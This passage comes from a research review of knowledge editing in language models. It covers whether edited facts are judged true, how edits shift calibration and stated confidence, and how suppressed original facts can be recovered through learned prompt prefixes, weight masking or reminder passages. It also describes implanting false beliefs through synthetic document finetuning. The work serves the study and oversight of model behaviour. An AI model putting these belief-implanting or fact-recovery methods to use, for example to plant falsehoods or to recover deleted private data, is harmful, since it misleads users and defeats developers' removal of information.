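| MEMIT, Llama | 98.2 / 64.6 | 95.4 / 64.4 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen | 86.0 / 31.2 | 82.4 / 47.3 | 42.0 / 16.8 |
| MEMIT, Qwen | 93.4 / 37.3 | 96.5 / 48.8 | 58.0 / 13.6 |

Edited models were usually much worse at judging the new fact than at producing it. On the fourth dataset, MQuAKE, Llama edited with MEMIT produced 96.7% of the new answers but scored 32.8% on the true/false test. Liu and colleagues describe a significant drop for every method, but its size varies, and AlphaEdit on Llama shows no drop on Wiki-Counterfact. The model matters as much as the editing method. AlphaEdit's accuracy on CounterFact was 76.5% with Llama and 31.2% with Qwen.

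The scoring somewhat understates accuracy. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false after. Suppose the unedited model calls 20 of 100 statements true. After editing, it still accepts 15 of those and also accepts 50 of the other 80. It endorses 65% of the statements, but because the 15 are excluded, it scores 50 out of 85, or 59%. For plainly false edits like the one about Darrieux, the unedited model should accept few of the statements, so the effect should be small.

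In another respect, the test is too easy to pass. It leaves out the old statement, so a model that accepted both "English" and "French", like those that Davidson and colleagues finetuned, could pass. It also leaves out unrelated false statements, which would control for a general shift towards answering "True".

Letting a model reason doesn't necessarily help it endorse an edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) gives the example of a model that recalled the edited claim that Japan's official language is Swedish, then reverted to Japanese as it reasoned.

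### The shortcut account

Liu and colleagues explain the gap by comparing editing to an adversarial attack, such as a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda that makes a classifier label it a gibbon. Both procedures look for the smallest change that forces a chosen output. An edit pushes the model to output "English" without specifying when it shouldn't. It may therefore link the name Darrieux to the word "English" without making the model treat "her mother tongue was English" as true.

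They tested this with negation. After an edit that made English the answer to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", they gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On CounterFact, Llama edited with MEMIT completed 98.2% of ordinary prompts with the new answer, and 69.4% of negated ones. They then used "is not English" as the edit, and the model completed 81.5% of ordinary prompts with the answer the edit had denied.

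The way these editors work makes such a result likely. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Darrieux" depends only on the words up to that point, so its key is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "is not". The edited matrix returns the value for "English" either way. Only later processing can take the "not" into account, and the edit doesn't adjust that processing to do so. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that some attention heads in later layers still carry the old fact, so those layers can also bring it back.

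Liu and colleagues did not report how unedited models handle the negated prompts. If the original Llama often completes "is not" with "French", a weakness with negation that it had before the edit explains part of the result. The completion "not English" is also ambiguous, because a model that still treats French as her mother tongue could correctly write it.

The results also vary too much to be explained only by a link between two words. Across the nine editors, Llama gave the new answer after negated prompts 67% to 77% of the time on CounterFact and 83% to 89% on ZsRE, but only 4% to 8% on Wiki-Counterfact. A link from "Darrieux" to "English" would not by itself lead a model to output "True", yet Llama edited with AlphaEdit scored 76.5% on that task. Some edits evidently affect the model's judgement, though much less reliably than they affect its answer.

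### Does multiple choice measure belief or context?

A multiple-choice question reminds the model of the old answer by listing it as an option. The RLEdit model may treat the new fact as true until "French" and "English" appear side by side, in which case the test measures how easily a reminder changes its answer.

The list reminds the model of both answers, however, and the unedited model chose the correct one more often than it produced it. This reminder doesn't undo every edit, since AlphaEdit's model saw the same options and chose the new answer 79.4% of the time. The true/false test provides better evidence because its statements leave out the old answer. With AlphaEdit on Llama and ZsRE, a gap of 23 points remained between producing the new answer and judging it true. But Liu and colleagues did not run this test on RLEdit or UltraEdit, whose choice rates were much lower than their production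 rates. For those two editors, the reminder could still explain the low choice rates, so the rates don't establish that the model "didn't learn" the new facts. They still matter to an overseer, because ordinary questions often mention the alternatives.

The order of the options could also distort the choices. In the prompts that Gu and colleagues list, the old answer is always option A and the new one option B. They tested whether order affected the unedited model, using three wordings of the prompt. It chose the new answer 40.7% of the time when that answer came first and 38.4% when it came second. When "uncertain" was also an option, the rates rose to 50.0% and 51.3%, which is odd because an extra option should draw choices away from the others.

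These checks make it unlikely that option order matters much for the unedited model, but Gu and colleagues did not repeat them on the edited models. Editing might create a preference for the letter A, which would make a model appear to favor its old answers. Swapping the options after the edit would show whether this happens.

The unedited model's rate also varied, from 33.7% in the main experiment to between 38% and 51% in the order checks. UltraEdit's 37.3% is below the order-check range, so there is no good evidence that UltraEdit changed the model's judgements. RLEdit's 41.9% is within that range. Only AlphaEdit's rate is clearly higher than any of the unedited model's rates without a helpful passage.

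## Does the model's confidence follow the edit?

The Darrieux edit could change the token probability of "English", the confidence the model states when asked, or both. Researchers have measured token probabilities on edited facts, but apparently no one has published a test of stated confidence on them. The evidence below on stated confidence therefore comes from unedited models.

### Two measures of calibration

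To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's mean probability with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their mean probability. ECE shows the size of the error but not its direction. The signed miscalibration score (MCS) shows the direction:

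MCS = Σ (n_b / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))

The score is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Without the absolute value, the bins don't affect the score, which is the mean probability minus the overall accuracy. Suppose an edited model gives the new answer to 90 of 100 prompts, with a mean probability of 0.60. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its score is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, so it is underconfident.

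A signed score can be near zero even when calibration errors are large. If half of a model's answers have a probability of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and the other half have a probability of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.5, the signed score is 0 but the ECE is 0.2.

### Token probability on edited facts

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, applied both measures to ten open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. These were five pairs, each with a base model and a version further trained as an assistant. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship in the model from the United States to Syria. The answer counted as correct was "United States of America" before the edit and "Syria" afterwards.

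They compared ROME with two other methods. MEND trains a small auxiliary network that turns the gradient from a single example into a weight update. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not a knowledge edit in the sense used here, but it is a useful comparison. The test facts came from ZsRE and from a set of counterfactuals based on Wikidata.

On the original prompts, ROME mostly improved calibration. ECE on the Wikidata facts fell in eight of the ten models. The results were worse for paraphrases such as "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". The table shows results for five of the models on Wikidata paraphrases, before and after editing with ROME.

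| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.216 → 0.403 | 0.107 → 0.066 | +0.104 → +0.030 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.250 → 0.690 | 0.127 → 0.143 | −0.123 → −0.143 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.205 → 0.642 | 0.051 → 0.089 | +0.038 → −0.086 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.125 → 0.673 | 0.038 → 0.157 | −0.031 → −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.178 → 0.379 | 0.052 → 0.049 | −0.015 → −0.021 |

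Accuracy rose in all ten models, but the signed score fell in every one and ECE got worse in six. On ZsRE paraphrases, the signed score fell in nine models and ECE got worse in eight. MEND sometimes left accuracy on paraphrases below its starting level, and its signed scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

The before-and-after comparison should probably exclude the two Qwen2.5 models. Both scored exactly 0% on both datasets before editing, which is hard to believe for models with 7 billion weights and suggests a problem with the scoring. The signed score on Wikidata paraphrases still fell in all eight remaining models, and ECE got worse in five of them.

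After ROME, the assistant version in all five pairs was either less underconfident than the base model or slightly overconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training push confidence in opposite directions and partly cancel out. If so, an edited chat model may be well calibrated only because two errors happen to offset each other.

### Why would a successful edit leave a model underconfident?

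Hasegawa and colleagues explain this by noting that an edit succeeds once the new answer is clearly more probable than any other, so the editing method doesn't need to raise that probability to match the accuracy. If the new answer has a probability of 0.4 and no other answer has more than 0.1, the new answer will rank first every time. Its accuracy is then 100%, and its signed score is −0.6.

This fits ROME's results on the original prompts, though ROME's stopping rule is stricter. The standard rule ends the search for the new value once the loss falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of at least 95% for the new answer. Excluding the two Mistral models, mean probabilities on the original Wikidata prompts were between 0.90 and 0.94 and accuracies were between 0.93 and 0.99, so the models were slightly underconfident.

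Early stopping doesn't explain the larger gap on paraphrases, since ROME doesn't optimise them. The IKE results also count against that explanation. IKE only puts the new fact in the prompt, so it has no optimiser that could stop early, yet the signed score on Wikidata paraphrases fell in nine of the ten models.

Part of the shift may come from the measure itself. A model's signed score can't be lower than minus its accuracy, because a probability can't be negative. Before the edit, Llama 3.2 3B was right on only 12.5% of the paraphrases, so its score could not have gone below −0.125. After the edit, its accuracy was 67.3%, so its score could have gone as low as −0.673. The gap between its mean probability and its accuracy grew roughly in proportion to accuracy, since the mean probability was about three-quarters of the accuracy both before the edit (0.094 against 0.125) and after it (0.516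 against 0.673).

Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because Hasegawa and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Three tokens at 0.8 each give 0.51, even though each is easily the model's first choice.

Token probability tracks the edit in that it rises a great deal for the new answer, and the rise carries over to other wordings. But it rises less than accuracy does: for Llama 3.2 3B, token probability rose by 42 percentage points and accuracy by 55.

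### Correct according to whom?

These figures count an answer as correct if it agrees with the edit, so a model with a false edit can score as underconfident even when it is badly overconfident about the facts. In the earlier example, the model gave the new answer to 90 of 100 prompts with a mean probability of 0.60, for a signed score of −0.30. If all the new answers are false, at most 10 of its answers can be true, and its signed score against the facts is at least +0.50.

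The purpose of the edit determines which figure matters. Hasegawa and colleagues describe a customer-service system that sends an answer automatically if its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise refers the question to a person. After a correction, underconfidence would send good answers to staff unnecessarily. After a malicious edit, it would help, because staff would see more of the false answers.

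### Do repeated answers agree?

Another way to measure how firmly a model holds a fact is to ask it the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. The model's stated confidence ought to match how consistent its answers are, though this consistency is a separate measure from both stated confidence and token probability.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, wrote six paraphrases of each question and sampled five responses to each, before and after a single edit. (They are a different group from Gu, Huang and colleagues, who studied surface compliance.) A separate model turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The researchers then computed two quantities: how far the responses to one paraphrase lie from their average, and how far the averages for different paraphrases lie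 from each other. They call the mean of the two the uncertainty, U, and report its relative growth:

ΔU = (U after − U before) / U before

Uncertainty grew in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and locate-then-edit method, by 12% to 86%. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, it grew by 31% on ZsRE and 24% on the Wikidata counterfactuals. Four other methods, including plain finetuning and IKE, also raised uncertainty on that model.

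Conventional scores can miss this instability. In one example, an edit made a model answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. When asked the same about his teammate Steph Curry, the edited model generated a claim that Curry had won a title with the Toronto Raptors, a team he never played for. The edit still got perfect scores for success and locality, partly because such scores often depend only on the first token of an answer.

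Gu, Zhang and colleagues checked whether ΔU reflects real damage by having two people rate answers to 20 edited questions and related ones on a scale from 0 to 5. AlphaEdit had the lowest ΔU (0.35), followed by MEMIT (0.43) and ROME (0.54). The researchers conclude that answers lose more quality when uncertainty grows more, but the ratings support this only loosely. The average loss was 0.43 points for AlphaEdit, 0.60 for ROME and 0.68 for MEMIT, so MEMIT lost the most even though ROME had the highest ΔU. ROME did lose the most relative to its score before editing, but that score was oddly much lower than those for the other two methods.

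ΔU also compares only two states of one model. A rise could mean that the new fact conflicts with what the model still associates with the subject, or that the edit made the model's writing less consistent in general. Measuring ΔU on the same questions after an unrelated edit would distinguish these explanations.

If the answers to an edited question vary more, a single token probability is a poor guide to them, as it already is for unedited models. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) had unedited models choose the true fact from a list of candidates, and found that most were overconfident when tested with one wording. They then used five wordings and averaged the probability of the chosen answer, counting it as zero for any wording where the model preferred another answer. For Qwen3.5 9B, this cut the calibration error from 0.114 to 0.034. Averaging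 should be even more informative after an edit, because the editor works on one wording and the overseer will probably use another.

### Confidence as edits accumulate

Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, taught a small Llama model unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws. They tested each fact with five answer options and recorded the probability the model gave each one. The table shows the average probability of the new answer as they added unrelated edits.

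| Editor | No edit | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A model guessing at random would give each option a probability of 0.20. After 100 edits, the new answer's probability was barely above that for three of the four editors. Reddy and Kuo say the probability fell less with AlphaEdit because it protects other knowledge.

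The decline shows that later edits weaken confidence in earlier ones. It doesn't show that calibration got worse, because a model that answers less reliably should also be less confident. Showing worse calibration would require the accuracy on the same questions at each step. One comparison suggests strong underconfidence. After 50 edits, the AlphaEdit model picked the new answer 93% of the time, while its average probability was 0.33 after 10 edits and 0.29 after 100. But the two results may come from different questions.

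The decline could come from a weaker edit or from general damage to the model's calibration. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) reports calibration on general exam questions that no edit targeted. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ECE was 0.296 before editing and between 0.311 and 0.340 after 1,000 MEMIT edits, depending on the order of the edits. Random changes to the weights, matched in size to a set of edits, gave 0.286 to 0.313. Calibration on unrelated questions therefore changed little under MEMIT. AlphaEdit's results were much less stable, with an ECE above 0.40 in two of three runs, but in those runs the model had also lost much of its ability to answer the questions.

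### How does a model arrive at a stated confidence?

When a model gives its confidence as a number such as "95", it predicts that number as text. Whether the number follows an edit depends on where in the network it comes from, and two studies from 2026 had rather different findings.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, traced how a model produces a confidence rating, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a factual question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to rate its confidence. They found that a representation of confidence forms in layers 21 to 25 at the line break just after the answer, before the model reaches the position where it must give a rating. Later layers copy the information to that position.

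The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues took the internal state at that line break from a low-confidence question and inserted it into a run on a high-confidence question. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. The cached information also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so the researchers argue that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

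Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied cases where this evaluation goes wrong. They had two 3-billion-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. The ratings were very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.49 for Qwen2.5 and 0.57 for Llama 3.2 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

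To find the cause, the researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, and replaced its answer in the conversation with the true one. They selected the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers, and traced most of the effect to a small set of MLP layers and attention heads in the middle and later layers. The set was largely the same across three datasets. Adjusting the ten most important parts reduced the ECE on PopQA to 0.11 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

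These parts responded to whether the answer was the model's own rather than whether it was true. When asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, for example, Qwen said "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". Zhao and colleagues replaced answers like this with the true one, a plausible wrong one such as "priest" or an unrelated one such as "board game". On average, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 points on an internal scale for true answers, 7.7 for plausible wrong ones and 8.7 for unrelated ones. Of the ten parts most important for confidence, only about three were also among the ten most important for retrieving facts.

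It is unclear how far this generalises, because the selection excluded cases where the true answer made the model more confident. When the researchers analysed those cases separately, they found a different set of parts, which included none of the original top ten. The models therefore seem somewhat sensitive to truth, but also strongly inclined to rate their own answers highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates this tendency by placing the same answer in either the model's message or the user's, then asking for a confidence rating.

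### The format changes the answer

Stated confidence also depends on how the overseer asks for it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the model is told only that it isn't in the white one. The pencil could be in either of the other two, so the model should express uncertainty about whether it is in the blue box.

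When the model completed a sentence in its own words, choosing between expressions like "is" and "might be", it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain stories. When it could reply "I don't know", the kind of reply that matters most after unlearning, it wrongly expressed certainty in 27% of them. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top rating in 80%.

The researchers also found 20 internal features that make the model more likely to express uncertainty. Strengthening them corrected about 94% of the errors in the model's own words and 30 of the 82 errors in the "I don't know" format, but only 1 of the 241 errors in the ratings. For the rating errors, the model already gave the rating "5" an average probability of 0.95, which left the features little room to change it.

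The 80% may overstate the problem, because a model asked how confident it is about the answer to the yes/no question could reasonably be certain that the story doesn't settle it. The stories also test reasoning from a text rather than recall of a stored fact. But an overseer who asks an edited model for a numerical confidence rating should at least expect most of the ratings to be high.

### A prediction for edited facts

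These results suggest that an edit may change a fact without changing the model's stated confidence, though nobody appears to have tested this. For example, the model might answer "French" with a confidence of 95 before the edit, and "English" with the same confidence afterwards. In both cases the model is giving its own answer, and the parts of the network that Zhao and colleagues identified would raise its stated confidence.

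The model's stated confidence may be correct even if the edit doesn't change it. If the edit works completely, the model should be as sure of "English" as it was of "French". But unchanged confidence can be wrong when an edit works only partly, which is common. After ROME, Llama 3.2 3B gave the new answer to 97.5% of the original Wikidata prompts but only 67.3% of the paraphrases. A stated confidence of 95 would suit the original prompts but be about 28 points too high for the paraphrases. Token probability averaged about 52% on those paraphrases, which is about 15 points too low. An overseer could therefore get one reading that is too high and another that is too low for the same edited fact.

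There are also reasons to expect the edit to change the model's stated confidence. In Kumaran and colleagues' account, the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The question contains Darrieux's name, and the edited matrix returns its new value at that name. If the evaluation uses that value, "English" should now seem to fit better than "French". Binder and colleagues' self-simulation account leads to a similar expectation.

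An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model for its confidence in "English" and in "French", presenting each once as the model's own answer and once as the user's. If the model only prefers its own answers, its ratings should depend on who gave the answer and not on which answer it was. If the evaluation uses the edited fact, confidence in "English" should rise and confidence in "French" should fall, even when both answers come from the user. Partial edits would distinguish the possibilities more clearly, because the model's stated confidence should then also fall as its answers become less consistent.

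## What happens when the old fact and the new one conflict?

After the Darrieux edit, "English" may compete with residual knowledge, which is whatever the model still holds of the original fact that her mother tongue was French. This residual knowledge affects what an accurate report about the edited fact would have to include. An edited model's weights can also conflict with documents that users put in the prompt, and such conflicts matter even for facts that nobody edited.

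### Does the old fact survive the edit?

The ROME formula suggests that an edited model might return to the old fact. The edit only adds to W, so the numbers that used to produce "French" are still part of the sum. The addition also has little effect on the output for keys that overlap little with the edited one. Text placed before Darrieux's name can change her key. If the changed key overlaps little with the edited one but still resembles Darrieux's enough for W to return her old value, the model should go back to "French".

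In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the input can bring back a model's pre-edit answers for most edited facts. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct with five locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and CoME, which uses unlearning to avoid conflicts between old and new facts. They then learned a short input from one set of edited facts and placed it before questions about 1,000 others. On average, the models returned to their pre-edit top answer, whether or not it was true, for 80.07% of these held-out facts. With a version of the input made of ordinary text, the figure was 49.0%.

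Before the input was added, the edits had success rates of 85% to 97%. The input was learned without the held-out facts, so it could not simply contain their answers. An input learned on a model edited with one method also worked on models edited with other methods, with an average recovery of about 79%. When Baser and colleagues gave the same input to the edited and unedited models, the models' final-layer states at the end of the prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without it.

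Some of the recovery may come from a general improvement in recall, because the input also raised the share of correct answers from unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average. It is also unclear how the input works. The edit's measured contribution shrank by 64% to 87%, but by about as much for facts the models did not recover as for facts they did.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of old facts in three models edited with ROME and MEMIT. They found that edits to very different facts depend on a shared subset of the edited layer's weights, between 4.5% and 15.3% of them. When they set those weights to zero, the models preferred the old answer to the new one for 68% to 82% of edits that had not been used to find the subset, up from between 0% and 7.2%. They did not restore the original weights, so the old answer must have come from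 what remained in the network.

Preferring the old answer to the new one is a fairly weak test, because an intervention could pass it by spoiling the edit. On a stricter test, the model's top answer matched the unedited model's for 60% to 78% of the unseen edits. Holmov and colleagues also ran these checks:

- Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only modestly in the worst case, from 10.78 to 12.53. In two cases where ROME had damaged the model, it fell.
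- On kinds of fact that had played no part in finding the subset, the old answer won for 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.
- When they blocked the same weights during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits need those weights to work.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that the original fact has little influence on the output. After ROME, GPT-2 XL gave its edited answers an average probability of 0.87, while the unedited model had given the original answers 0.045. A very high token probability can therefore result from an edit rather than from well-established knowledge.

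In both studies, the models may have guessed some of the old answers rather than recalled them. The name Danielle Darrieux suggests French, for example, so a model no longer influenced by the edit could guess her language even if it had not kept the fact. Repeating the tests on facts that nobody could guess from the name would settle this. Neither study tested synthetic document finetuning, so the results apply only to locate-then-edit methods.

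### An isolated new fact

*STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how the old and new facts can coexist. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London. The researchers compared the model's internal states for this fact with its states for things it already knew about London, such as that the Thames flows through it. For the known facts, the probability of "London" rose gradually from layer to layer. For the edited fact, it rose sharply in the middle layers and soon levelled off, and the internal states followed a separate path from those for the known facts.

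The new fact therefore seems to reach the output by a shortcut, without being connected to the model's other knowledge of London. Jeong and colleagues added a term to the editing objective that pulls the edited fact towards the known ones. With this term, ROME's score on GPT-J rose from 32.4 to 37.0 on questions that require reasoning from the new fact. The gain is small, so either the term only partly connects the new fact to the known ones or isolation isn't the main obstacle to such reasoning.

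### When the prompt mentions the old answer

An ordinary sentence can sometimes bring the old answer back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* tests three kinds of text placed before a prompt about the edited fact: an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct then gave the old answer on CounterFact edits.

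| Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

The researchers built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the old answer. These rates are therefore not base rates, and an overseer can't conclude that 73% of AlphaEdit's edits would fail after a summary. But they didn't use AlphaEdit to select cases, so its high rates at least show that it has the same weakness.

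The researchers traced the reversal to two places in the network. In the early layers, the added text weakens the new answer's build-up at the subject's last token, though the old answer doesn't overtake it there. In the later layers, certain attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) write the old answer into the position from which the model predicts the next word. These heads explain part of the effect. Disabling them in models edited with ROME or MEMIT cut the old answer's probability by 16 to 25 percentage points. In Llama with ROME, it fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%.

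It is less clear that the heads retrieve the old answer from the weights. All three kinds of text mention it, so the heads may be copying "French" from the prompt. A question about Italian would help separate the two explanations. If the model then answered "Italian" just as often, the reversal would show that the edit is easy to disturb, but it would be little evidence of what the model has kept. The experiments by Baser and by Holmov are better evidence of residual knowledge because they don't supply the old answer.

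### What would an accurate report say?

If an edited model sometimes answers "English" and sometimes "French", a single answer doesn't show that it gives both. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger et al., 2025) argues that a model should instead describe the whole range of its answers, for example "It's most likely English, but it could be French". The paper tests whether unedited models can do this by comparing each description with 50 sampled answers to the same question.

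The models could not reliably describe the range of answers they might give when simply asked. For Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, the usual single answer left out real alternatives on 46% of questions. Having the model reason about the possible answers first caused the opposite error on 36% of questions, where it listed alternatives although its samples all agreed. Sampling the model repeatedly and then having it summarise the samples did work. With 20 samples, this gave descriptions at least as good as the single answer in all 16 standard chat models tested. An overseer could do the same with an edited model, but the summary would not count as introspection because the model would be reading its own output.

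Sampling also misses old facts that the edit suppresses in every sample. Suppose the edited model answers "English" in all 100 samples but returns to "French" after certain inputs. A report of "English" tracks the edit and accurately describes the model's answers to the ordinary question, but it omits that the model would answer differently in another context and may still store the original fact. A fuller report might be "I answer English, but I also have associations that point to French".

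The input that Baser and colleagues learned restored the right original answers for hundreds of facts it had not been fitted to. That requires information about each fact, which has to come from the model or from clues in the question. With enough searching, someone could probably find an input that makes a model produce almost any answer, and a report can't be expected to list them all. But an input found that way for one arbitrary answer would not also restore the right answers to other questions.

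Whether the fuller report matters depends on who is asking. A user who wants to know Darrieux's mother tongue needs only the answer, but a developer who edited the model to remove a private address needs to know whether the address can still be recovered, which a confident statement of the replacement doesn't show.

Asking a model directly whether it retains the old fact is difficult because the wording of the question can influence the answer. "Do you also associate her with French?" puts the old answer in the prompt, which may bring the old fact back or let the model copy it. "Do you have any other answer in mind?" avoids this, but if Holmov and colleagues are right, the edit may also suppress the old fact when the model answers that question. None of these studies asked edited models to report whether they retained the old fact.

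### Weighing a document against memory

A model with a search tool constantly has to decide whether to rely on a document or on the knowledge stored in its weights. Gu, Huang and colleagues found that, for edited facts, one short passage could undo most of AlphaEdit's effect on the model's choices. Anand tested whether editing also changes how a model makes this decision about other facts. He applied 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits mentioned. Before the edits, the model had confidently answered all 174 correctly under three wordings of each question.

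For each fact, Anand gave the model a passage and compared the probabilities of two answers:

M = log P(alternative | question, passage) − log P(remembered | question, passage)

For example, suppose the answer stored in the model is that Montesquieu's mother tongue was French, but a passage gives it as Italian. If the model assigns "Italian" a probability of 0.6 and "French" 0.2, M is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. M is positive here because the passage's answer is more probable, and it would be negative if the stored answer were more probable. The farther M is from zero, the larger the ratio between the two probabilities.

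The contradicting passages for a given fact all named the same alternative and differed only in how they presented it. Some presented it as a genuine update, which the model should accept. Others made a plain false claim or backed it with unsupported authority, and the model should reject those. Anand also included passages that agreed with the model's memory.

After editing, these log-odds varied less from fact to fact. With a cautiously tuned LoRA, which trains a small adapter on one fact at a time, their standard deviation fell by 36% on plain false claims. The average shift would have been misleading because increases on some facts offset decreases on others. On the median fact, the LoRA model became less likely to accept the claims, while a model edited with MEMIT became more likely to accept them.

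### Does confidence still separate right from wrong?

A smaller spread isn't necessarily harmful. If every margin halved, the model would make the same decisions, and their order from firmest to least firm would stay the same. To measure harm, Anand used a risk-coverage curve. He ranked the decisions from firmest to least firm and imagined a system that acts only on those at the top of the ranking. Coverage is the share of decisions the system acts on, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. A smaller area under the curve is better.

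Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the mistake is its least firm decision, the risk is 0 at coverages of 25%, 50% and 75%, and 0.25 at full coverage, for an average of about 0.06. If the mistake is its firmest decision, the risks are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, for an average of 0.52. Both models are 75% accurate, but only the one with the lower average risk is useful to a system that can decline to answer.

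The table shows how much the area grew after 1,000 edits. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The noise rows show models that Anand changed randomly instead of editing.

| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Growth in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Noise matched in size to an editor's changes | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Severe noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |
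| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |

The gentle LoRA model scored exactly the same on the exam as before, but its area grew about twenty times as much as the area for matched noise. The area can also grow because a model makes more mistakes overall, so the error rates matter too. Anand reports, without naming the editor, that error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 0.217 to 0.342, roughly three times the increase in overall error. Most of the added errors were therefore in the decisions a system would be most likely to act on.

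MEMIT is arguably better evidence than gentle LoRA that editing does something that general damage doesn't, because it did the same harm while only slightly worsening exam accuracy and perplexity. Anand treats gentle LoRA as the cleanest case because exam accuracy didn't change, but the model's perplexity nearly tripled, and severe noise that raised perplexity to a similar level did almost as much harm.

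Whether the content of the edits matters is less certain. With a more aggressive LoRA, Anand trained each edit towards another fact's answer, and after 100 edits this reproduced the whole loss of spread, so he treats that loss as an effect of finetuning in general. After 1,000 edits the same control ruined the model, so it couldn't show whether the content mattered at that number.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. On Mistral-7B, gentle LoRA increased the area by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three runs that differed only in the order of the edits. Each increase was more than ten times the largest increase from matched noise, so the direction seems reliable. A repeat on ZsRE found an increase of 0.074, but it used only 66 facts.

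When Anand also tested open-ended answers with retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after gentle LoRA editing and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, so ordinary use should cause fewer errors. The model's margins did not always show which answers to distrust. They predicted failures better than the model's pre-edit confidence did for LoRA, but worse for MEMIT.

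These experiments measure log-odds, so they don't show how much confidence the model would report. If reported confidence draws on the same internal information, as Kumaran and colleagues' results make plausible, an edited model could report high confidence in wrong decisions about facts the edit didn't target. Its reports would then fail to track the edits, because they would also change for unedited facts.

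An ordinary calibration test might not reveal the problem. Gentle LoRA raised expected calibration error on exam questions by less than 0.003. Those questions came without passages, so the damage may be confined to cases where the model has to weigh a document against its memory. To detect it, an overseer would have to test the model on unedited facts with conflicting documents, before and after the edits, and check how often its most confident decisions are wrong.

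## Does the model defend and explain the new fact as its own belief?

An overseer who doubts an edited model's answer will probably press it with questions like "Do you really think so?" and "Why?". If the model treats the new fact as its own belief, it should use the fact when nobody mentions it, stand by it when challenged, and give reasons for it. Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of the first two behaviours, mainly on models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The evidence on whether models give reasons comes from other studies and is more limited.

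### Twenty-four implanted claims

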